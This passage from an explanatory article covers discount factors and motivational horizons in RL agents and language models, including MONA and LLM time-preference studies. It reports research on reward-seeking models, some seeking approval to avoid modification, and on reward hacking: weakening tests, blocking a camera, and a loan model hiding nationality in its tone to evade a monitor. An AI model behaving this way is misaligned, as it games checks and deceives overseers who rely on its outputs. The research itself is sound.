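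Carlsmith tentatively thinks that training on longer episodes makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. It gives an agent more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which could make it easier for a longer-term goal to form. He notes, however, that the basic argument against such goals applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month, because in either case training doesn't directly reward concern for anything after the episode.

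### Recent work on reward-seeking models

In 2026, researchers began to test related ideas on language models. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behavior in which a model represents its grader (whatever scores or monitors it) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers call reward-seeking terminal if the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, and instrumental if it seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A terminal reward-seeker's motivational horizon could end when the grader gives its score, while an instrumental reward-seeker's could be far longer.

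*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's judgment and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, then checked whether the models' behavior also changed. They found that training a model to exploit flaws in its scoring can make it more reward-seeking.

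This supports Christiano's expectation that reinforcement learning can produce agents that attend to reward, but it doesn't establish that reward is their main goal in Turner's sense, or what their horizon is. Apollo Research, which worked on the measurements, acknowledges in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* that all the results fit both terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, although it thinks terminal reward-seeking describes current models better. To tell the two apart, it proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether the graders have power over its long-term goals. A model that wants approval only as an end in itself should behave the same either way, while an instrumental reward-seeker should care less about graders who have no such power.

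Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the same training could plausibly make a model want a high reward on the current episode, reinforcement for each individual action, or to be deployed regardless of its reward. All three goals are simple and fit the training well. A model that wants reinforcement for an action needs to look only as far as the next update, while one that wants to be deployed might look well past the end of training.

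Redwood Research also describes a motivation as a pattern in the model that favors actions predicted to lead to some result, which can be as minor as a closing bracket in a piece of code. A model can have many such motivations without a coherent long-term goal.

### The strongest claim on each side

The premises about how updates work support the claim that a training discount does not determine an agent's motivational horizon. Agents with very different horizons can earn the same reward throughout training, so a low γ cannot rule out a long-term goal. The claim that long-term goals are likely requires further premises about which goals gradient descent tends to find, and the evidence for those is mostly analogy and intuition.

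The premises about penalties support the claim that updates will weaken any long-term goal that makes an agent choose later benefits over reward that counts in training. The claim assumes that training often presents this choice and that the agent isn't behaving well just to avoid modification. It is reasonable to expect a short motivational horizon in an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns under a steep discount in an environment full of such choices. There is much less reason to expect one in a model that can already make long-term plans and knows that it is in training.

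## Short-horizon training that produces long-horizon behavior

Some agents trained with a short horizon, even γ = 0, learn to give up reward now for more reward later. This can happen because the designers built a forecast of later outcomes into each reward, or because a process outside the learning algorithm keeps the agents that do well over a longer period. A low γ therefore doesn't guarantee short-horizon behavior. The training horizon still matters, and some researchers shorten it to keep agents from learning harmful plans.

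### Putting the future into the reward

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed potential-based reward shaping, which adds potential terms of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can't detect these terms. They leave the best policy unchanged for a learner that discounts with the same γ, but can change it for a learner with a different discount factor. Designers can use this to make a shortsighted learner act for the long run.

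To do so, they set Φ to V*, the return that an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally from then on. The shaped reward is then

r + γV*(next state) − V*(current state)

The first two terms add up, on average, to the long-run value of taking the action and acting optimally afterward. Subtracting V*(current state) gives the action's advantage, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any worse one. A learner with γ = 0 therefore picks the best long-run action in every state.

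For example, suppose an agent can walk from a start room through a hall to a vault. In the first two rooms, it can take a reward of 1 and finish, or walk on for no reward. In the vault, it can take a reward of 3 and finish, or leave with nothing. With a long-run discount factor of 0.9, the vault is worth 3, the hall 2.7 and the start room 2.43.

| Room | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
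|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the 1 | 1 | 1 − 2.43 = −1.43 |
| Start | Walk on | 0 | 0.9 × 2.7 − 2.43 = 0 |
| Hall | Take the 1 | 1 | 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 |
| Hall | Walk on | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0 |
| Vault | Collect the 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Vault | Leave | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

A learner with γ = 0 takes the 1 in the start room if it trains on the original rewards, but walks to the vault, however far away it is, if it trains on the shaped ones. At the fork, going left gives a reward of 1 now and going right gives 3 in 50 steps. Shaping with undiscounted values makes the immediate reward 1 − 3 = −2 for going left and 0 for going right, so the learner with γ = 0 goes right. An agent trained on the original rewards with γ = 0.97 goes left.

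But designers need to know V*, which usually means they have already solved the task. A less accurate forecast helps less. Suppose they calculate Φ from a policy that takes the 1 whenever it can, so that the hall is worth only 1. In the hall, the learner still walks on, because 0.9 × 3 is more than 1. In the start room, it takes the 1, because walking on appears to be worth only 0.9. If the designers then recalculated Φ from the learner's improved policy, the hall would be worth 2.7 and the learner would walk on from the start room too. Repeated improvements that each look one step ahead can therefore produce a long plan.

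### Learning a reward that compensates for discounting

*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) proposes learning a replacement reward from experience. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of the replacement rewards should also maximize the undiscounted sum of the original rewards.

The paper first proves that suitable rewards exist. One version adds to each reward 1−γ times the optimal value of the next state, which is the part of the future that discounting would remove. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a path that pays 0.5 twice and one that pays 0 and then 2. With γ below one third, it chooses the first path, although the second has the higher total. With the replacement rewards, an agent with γ = 0.2 chooses the second path.

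| Original rewards | Discounted sum | Replacement rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9, then 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, then 2 | 0.4 | 1.6, then 2 | 2 |

The discounted sums of the replacement rewards equal the undiscounted totals of the original ones.

Another version divides the reward at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discounting exactly, so every path keeps its place in the ranking by total reward. Tessler and Mannor prove that no replacement reward can always preserve the whole ranking when γ = 0. If two paths begin with the same step and then give a reward of 2 or −1, an agent with γ = 0 has to score them equally, so a third path that gives a reward of 1 can't rank between them. The agent can still act well without the whole ranking, as long as it gets a higher reward for the step that leads toward the 2 and then for the right choice at the next step.

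The algorithm records stretches of the agent's experience and compares them in pairs. It trains a network to assign new rewards so that the stretch with the higher undiscounted total of original rewards also has the higher discounted sum of new ones. The agent trains on the new rewards while the network is still learning to assign them.

For example, in a small grid world, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the far wall, except that a step in a puddle gives −0.5. An agent trained on these rewards with γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and scores −11, although the best possible score is −6.5. With replacement rewards calculated from the first formula, even an agent that considered only the next reward would take the best route to the wall.

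Tessler and Mannor also trained a simulated hopping robot with TD3 and scored it on undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Score with original rewards | Score with learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
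| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | No limit | 1,474 | 1,331 |

At γ = 0.97, the learned rewards more than tripled the average score. At γ = 0.9, they nearly doubled it, but it stayed far below the best scores. Results at γ = 0.9 also varied a lot between runs, probably because a useful reward is harder to learn when the horizon is very short. The method did not reduce the instability at γ = 1. It requires much more computation, but no extra experience in the environment.

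The robots trained with γ = 0.97 and learned rewards kept the same effective horizon of 33 steps. They behaved much less shortsightedly than one would expect from their discount factor alone, because the learned rewards contained information about what happened later.

### Cooperating with a future self

Long-horizon behavior can also appear when the reward includes no forecast. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action and receives one of four rewards at each step.

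| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ = 0, the update credits each action only with the current reward, so training should teach the agent to defect.

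In this game, the designers want the agent to defect. The game represents situations in which a system could make its future work easier by changing its environment, but its designers don't want it to. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately if it drove away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Setting γ to 0 looks like a simple way to remove this incentive, because the benefit comes later.

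Each agent's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, and the agent could not observe its previous action. Krueger and colleagues first trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, using γ = 0. The agents learned to defect, as intended.

They then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Between replacements, the agents still learned with γ = 0. The payoffs were the same as before, and selection depended only on the reward at the last step of each interval. Yet with large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated more than they defected.

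Shorter intervals between rounds of selection gave selection more chances to counteract the updates toward defection. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They expected larger populations to contain more agents that happened to cooperate unusually often, and selection could then copy those agents.

A similar effect appeared in a prediction task. Agents predicted two random numbers at each step, and the best prediction for both was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Agents under ordinary training learned to predict 0, while agents under population-based training often predicted more than 0.5, which was less accurate at that step but helped at the next.

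Developers apply selection when they keep the settings that score best. Population-based training applies it more strongly, because it copies what the agents have learned as well as their settings, many times during a single training run.

### Selection over time and correlation with the past

Krueger and colleagues identify two mechanisms that could explain the cooperation. One is that selection covers a longer span than each update. An agent that cooperated throughout an interval gets 0 on the last step, while one that defected throughout gets −0.5. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though every update within the interval favored defection.

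To test this mechanism separately, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the agents to maximize total reward over the interval. The agents then learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step.

But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. The other mechanism, a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions, could explain this. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to get the higher payoffs that follow cooperation.

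An example adapted from theirs shows how this can protect cooperation. Five agents are cooperating and scoring 0 when one of them switches to defecting. It scores 0.5, so selection replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The copy also scores 0.5 at first, because the previous action in its environment was cooperation, but the original defector now scores −0.5. One step later, both defectors score −0.5. The remaining cooperators still score 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

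The correlation can matter without selection among agents. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent with γ = 0. It estimated each action's value by averaging the rewards it had received for that action, then chose the action with the higher average, except that 10% of the time it picked at random.

If the agent's previous action had been cooperation half the time, defecting would have given an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeated its previous action, so cooperating mostly gave a reward of 0 and defecting mostly gave −0.5. Whenever defecting began to look better, the agent could defect several times in a row and get enough low rewards to make cooperating look better again.

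In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including these five, it mostly cooperated in 10, and the pattern persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But they had started the agent with an artificial memory of defecting and receiving −0.5, and had set its previous action to cooperation. Without an initialization like this, it always learned to defect. The experiment is good evidence that γ = 0 can fail to produce shortsighted behavior, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

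### Moving agents between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which agents rotate through separate copies of the environment. If an agent cooperates and then moves to another copy, the next agent in the copy it left gets the benefit. Selection no longer favors the cooperator, because a competitor received the reward for its sacrifice.

This brought cooperation and the distorted predictions close to their levels under ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating in every run. The main exception was a population of 10 agents with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

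Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. The system predicted which type of article each user would click and showed the most likely type first. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users with little interest in what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

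Rotating the recommenders did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, so a system that has adapted to one group of users may need to behave differently with another. Real groups of users would also differ, so this failure is a serious limitation. But the simulation was deliberately crude, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real recommender.

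### Crediting one step at a time

Shortening the training horizon can still prevent long-horizon behavior when the designers control what else enters the training signal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test at one step to pass it at the next.

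MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Training credits each action only with the reward at that step, as if γ were 0. The reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. An agent can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea, but later rewards don't teach it plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

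This resembles the shaping construction but uses the overseer's forecast in place of the optimal value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast were the true optimal value of the next state, training would produce an optimal policy. If the forecast were based on an expert's policy, the agent would do at least as well as the expert, as measured by the original reward. Both results assume perfect optimization.

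Experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they credited first-step actions with second-step rewards.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the code counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

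Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.1 for writing correct tests, whether easy or thorough, and its code then receives 1 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the choice of easy tests with 1.1 and thorough tests with 0.7. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it gives the model no reason to make the tests easier.

The results over ten runs matched this reasoning. Ordinary training produced very simple tests and code that passed them, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA earned less reward but produced code that did better on the separate tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to learn, and they think this prompt affected training in subtle ways.

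In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Over five runs, the model given ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, even though the monitor gave almost no penalties. The model had hidden the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh applicant who should be accepted, it called the requested loan relatively small compared with her income. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it emphasized how little disposable income she had. When the researchers changed the nationalities but kept the correct answers, the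 score fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and encoded it in the text. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training.

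### How far ahead training can safely look

Farquhar and colleagues used a third task to vary the training horizon. An agent in a grid world earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to earn the reward only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

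The agent pushed in one box as intended when it had a one-step horizon and an accurate forecast of the reward for the intended behavior. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

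Whether this is safe depends on what the forecast measures as well as how accurate it is. The researchers calculated theirs from a policy that pushed in a single box. If they had used the optimal value under the actual reward, the forecast would have included the benefit of blocking the camera, and an agent with a one-step horizon would have learned to block it.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in the loan task when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. They gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of that model's decision as the approval, instead of judging the application itself. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in the tone of its summary, which influenced the fixed model. They therefore recommend that approval depend on whether an action seems useful to the overseer, without using the action's results.

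Even an overseer who only makes predictions could reintroduce the hack by relying on someone else. If the overseer used a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a good score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

### What the short horizon costs

Agents trained with MONA usually earn less reward than agents trained the ordinary way, and some of that loss may reflect worse performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first reaction would have disapproved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought the risks were still limited.

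The method doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. It could also exaggerate to the overseer how useful its current action was. Designers can reduce these problems by choosing steps small enough to evaluate, but smaller steps give the overseer more planning to do.

Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't always make its behavior safer or reduce the total reward it earns. Farquhar and colleagues construct an environment in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent takes the better long-term path because that path happens to have the higher reward at the first step. A short-horizon agent could also set up a reward hack by accident if the hack's first step had some other immediate benefit.

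In another experiment, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so the experiment provides no evidence that the shorter horizon helped. The researchers attribute the return to competition to difficulties with training.

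### Long-horizon behavior without a long-horizon motive

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma clearly show the difference between behavior and motive. Each agent's policy is a single probability, so it can't represent the next step or a preference about it. When an agent cooperates, its behavior benefits later steps, but the agent has no motivational horizon.

A more capable agent could have several reasons for the same behavior. If it learns from the shaped rewards to pass up both offers of 1 on its way to the vault, it might want the 3, want approval for its next step, or just have a habit of walking on. The designers could test this by emptying the vault and letting the agent see that it is empty. An agent that wanted the 3 would take the 1, while one with only a habit would keep walking. An agent that wanted approval would do whatever it expected the designers to approve, and might keep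 walking if it thought they didn't know the vault was empty.

The absence of long-horizon behavior is also limited evidence about motives. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt them. A model that developers had given a lasting character through other training might pursue a hack that its one-step rewards never encouraged. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a 2020 critique by Richard Ngo, who warned that even a model with myopic training might learn to plan toward longer-term results within its own reasoning.

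## Measured time preferences of language models and animals

Researchers measure how people and animals discount the future by offering them intertemporal choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Since at least 2023, they have put similar choices to language models, usually as questions about money. Some models' answers fit a discount curve well, but the same model can look patient in one test and impatient in another. Even if the results were stable, we could not infer from them which discount factor developers used in training, or predict the results from that discount factor.

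### From choices to a discount rate

Suppose someone who is due to receive $100 in 30 days would accept $75 today instead, but would turn down $70. Their indifference point, the amount today that they value as much as the later $100, lies somewhere between the two. Researchers find indifference points for several delays and fit a curve to them. For people, the usual curve is the hyperbolic form

V = A/(1 + kD)

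where A is the delayed amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth now, and k is the discount rate. A higher k means more impatience. With D in days and k = 0.013, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.39, or about $72. With k = 0.005, it is worth 100/1.15, or about $87.

A constant discount factor of 0.989 per day would also make the $100 worth about $72. The two curves differ more at longer delays. At a delay of one year, the $100 is worth about $17 on the hyperbolic curve and less than $2 with the constant factor.

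A common shortcut is a 27-choice questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives a typical item, a choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days. Anyone who chooses the $85 must have a k below about 0.0004. Researchers then find the k that best fits all 27 answers.

### GPT-4o's discount curve

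Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as the $1,000. For example, if that sum was $2,000 for a one-year delay, money a year away had a weight of one half.

A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve, which has a constant discount factor, fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis, so this trend doesn't cover them.

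The hyperbolic shape alone doesn't support their inference that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because that weight also depends on the discount rate k. With k = 0.1 per day, a hyperbolic discounter values $100 in a year at less than $3, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.999 per day values it at $69.

### Patient on a questionnaire, impatient in a search

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questionnaire to several models, including two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Kirby's original study compared heroin users with a control group, so the researchers also told the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user would.

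| Who answered | k per day | Present worth of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3 4B, as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3 8B, as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Human control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Human heroin users | 0.025 | $57 |

The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than the control group's. But a second test of the two Qwen models gave very different results. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched its choice. The median k for Qwen3 4B was 0.018 and the mean was 0.076. This model had seemed about five times as patient as the control group on the questionnaire, but it seemed less patient than them in the second test. Changing the later reward by one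 dollar sometimes reversed an answer even though the reasoning barely changed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models lack the stable preferences that people show on such tests.

Asking for a chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, affected the two model sizes differently. With a chain of thought, the 4B model often took the immediate money however large the later sum became, so it had a switch point on only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 without one. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum in the same question was $85, it mentioned possible inflation as a reason not to wait.

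In the 8B model, a chain of thought raised the number of switch points from 8 to 12, and the model compared the two options more carefully. It became very patient only when it was also answering as a heroin user. It then chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and its stated reason was that waiting would help its recovery. Without the persona, its mean k hardly changed, from 0.084 to 0.086. The contrast between the two model sizes therefore depends partly on how each model played a role.

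The written reasoning didn't always match the answer. In one case, the 4B model's reasoning supported taking $14 today, but its answer was $280 in 19 days.

### A payment that arrives after the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether the choices of 30 models would meet a deadline. Each model answered 960 questions that offered a choice between an investment payment of $20,000 in six months and a larger one, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one, two or five years. Only the six-month payment could arrive in time, so it was the correct choice for those questions whatever the model's time preference.

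The model that the researchers studied most closely, a version of Qwen3 4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose the ten-year payment 47 to 53% of the time. It nearly always picked whichever option came first, so its answer changed when the researchers swapped the order. Several commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seem to have done so by taking the six-month payment for any deadline under ten years, a rule that failed at longer deadlines.

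When the question had no deadline, the order of the options also affected how patient some models looked.

| Model | Chose ten-year payment when listed first | Chose ten-year payment when listed second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, main model studied | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
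| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% | 88% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose the option presented second, so its overall figure is weak evidence of a mild preference for waiting. Qwen3 4B, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 favored the later payment in either order, which is better evidence of a default preference.

Even if a model has a stable default time preference, a discount rate measured by questionnaire may not predict its choices in another test. At Qwen3 4B's questionnaire rate of k = 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. But every version of Qwen3 4B in the investment test chose the ten-year payment at least 96% of the time, averaged over the three possible sums.

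### Shifting the preference from inside the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce these choices. They copied internal activity from one prompt into another to see which parts changed the answer, and compared the results with those from other methods. The evidence pointed to the middle and upper layers.

They then tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs. They took the pattern from a simple classifier that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. At its most effective setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise the chance of a long-term answer from 50% to 77% if the two had been equally likely. In open-ended writing, steering toward the short term produced text about handling emergencies, and steering toward the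 long term produced text about strategy. Stronger steering made the writing worse.

This evidence is suggestive and comes from one small model and mainly one kind of financial question. But the steering changed the model's apparent patience without retraining, so whatever discount factor its developers had used stayed the same.

### Choices that fit no discount curve

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found less orderly time preferences than Mazeika and colleagues had. They offered models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. For each model, they estimated how its chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. Anyone who discounts the future should require a larger premium for a longer delay.

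Most of the models didn't show this pattern. Qwen3 4B, even when it reasoned before answering, required a smaller premium for a longer delay. The clearest exception was Qwen3 8B, whose required premium rose with the delay as expected, but the size of the premium depended on whether its reasoning was on.

Qwen3 4B did better on gambles with known odds than on choices involving time. When it reasoned about the gambles, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payment. But it also had trouble with pricing, setting a lower price for an object when selling it than when buying it, the reverse of what people usually do.

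Tak and colleagues' results may be compatible with GPT-4o's neat curve, because they tested mostly small open models and Mazeika and colleagues found clearer hyperbolic discounting in larger models. However, GPT-4o did badly in another test. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment after one week and a payment after four. The later payment was always 20 cents, while the sooner one fell from 20 cents to 13 cents down the list. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. Someone who is indifferent between 19 cents after one week and 20 cents after four, for example, has a discount factor of 0.95 for the three weeks between them.

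GPT-4o's answers to this list were scattered, and they shifted toward impatience when the prompt told the model to be future-oriented. The format may be part of the reason, since a model has to summarize eight choices about a few cents in one number. Some other models, such as Grok-3, gave the same answer every time.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, followed the instructions well. As the prompt changed from present-oriented to future-oriented, their calculated discount factors covered most of the possible range of 0.62 to 0.95. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made little difference.

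These models' answers show that they can distinguish patient from impatient behavior, but not which of the two, if either, they would show without an instruction. Both models gave future-oriented answers when the prompt told them to act as an AI, but acting as an AI may be just another role.

Earlier work had also found that the wording matters. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that GPT-4 valued $100 in a year at about $32 when prompted in languages whose grammar strongly marks the future, and at about $35 in languages that mark it weakly. Asking for a chain of thought raised these values to about $42 and $44. Reasoning therefore made GPT-4 more patient, although in later work it made Qwen3 4B less patient. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to several models and judged them "much more irrational than rational" about time.

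### Days and tokens

A measured k is not comparable to the γ from a model's training, because γ applies to each token, step or turn, k applies to each day, and no training setting converts one into the other.

A language model asked to choose between money today and money in 30 days can pick either by writing a single letter, and the 30 days never pass. If developers rewarded the answer in training, the reward would arrive after the same number of tokens for either choice, so γ would discount it equally.

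Even if we ignored this and treated γ = 0.99 as the model's discount factor for money, we would still have to decide how much calendar time one step represents.

| If one step lasted | $100 in 30 days would be worth |
|---|---|
| 30 days | $99 |
| 1 day | $74 |
| 1 hour | 7 cents |
| 1 minute | Practically nothing |

The training settings don't determine which row to use. The value in the second row happens to be close to the $72 for Kirby's control group, so someone who assumed that a step lasts a day could conclude that the model discounts like a person.

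Converting tokens to seconds using the model's writing speed wouldn't solve the problem. At 50 tokens per second, γ = 0.9999 per token has an effective horizon of 200 seconds, so money 30 days away would be worthless to a model that adopted γ as its preference. Group-relative training effectively uses γ = 1 within a response, and a model that adopted that value would wait any length of time for an extra cent. Neither prediction matches the measured choices. A constant γ also can't produce GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve, whatever length of time we assign to a step.

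### What answers about money leave out

The answers may simply imitate human text. People discount hyperbolically, and a model trained on what they write could reproduce the pattern without having any time preference of its own. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences in general become more alike as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training data is a major reason. Two other results also suggest imitation. When Qwen3 4B answered as a heroin user, its discount rate rose by a factor of about 1.6, fairly close to the factor of about 2 between the human groups. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked Grok to explain an answer, it referred to what "most people" would find worth waiting for.

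A model may also treat the question as a financial calculation. *LLM economicus?* notes that the rational choice between payments depends on things like interest rates. At 5% a year, $100 in 30 days is worth about $99.60 today to anyone who can borrow and save at that rate, however patient they are. A model that waits for the $100 instead of taking $95 now might be applying this rule, or it might be giving the advice it thinks a user should follow.

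The formula for k also assumes that $200 is worth twice as much to the model as $100. If it isn't, k partly measures how the model values money, because choices between single dated payments can't separate the values of the rewards from the discount rate. A model might also care little about money but a lot about finishing its task or avoiding modification, and it could discount those at a different rate or not at all.

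The biggest limitation is that the model receives no money and doesn't experience the consequences of its choice. A coding agent faces a more realistic trade-off when it chooses between a quick fix that passes today's tests and a design that takes longer but will be easier to maintain. If questionnaire results predicted such choices, they would be much stronger evidence about what drives an agent. None of these four studies tested this, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues list tasks that require a series of actions as future work.

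### Many discount factors in one brain

Researchers can give animals real rewards, such as food or water, and real delays. *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011) reports that the hyperbolic curve describes both human and animal choices well. Even in animals, the discount in a learning signal need not match the preference their choices reveal. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal something like the one-step error in reinforcement learning, the difference between what happened and what the brain predicted. Masset and co-authors (2025) found that different dopamine neurons in mice learn with different discount factors. A mouse choosing between two rewards can't follow each discount factor separately, so its preference depends on how its brain combines the signals. If the brain averaged them, the mouse could discount roughly hyperbolically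 even if each neuron discounted at a constant rate, like the Atari agent that averaged the values from its many heads. A researcher who measured only one neuron could then misjudge the mouse's patience.
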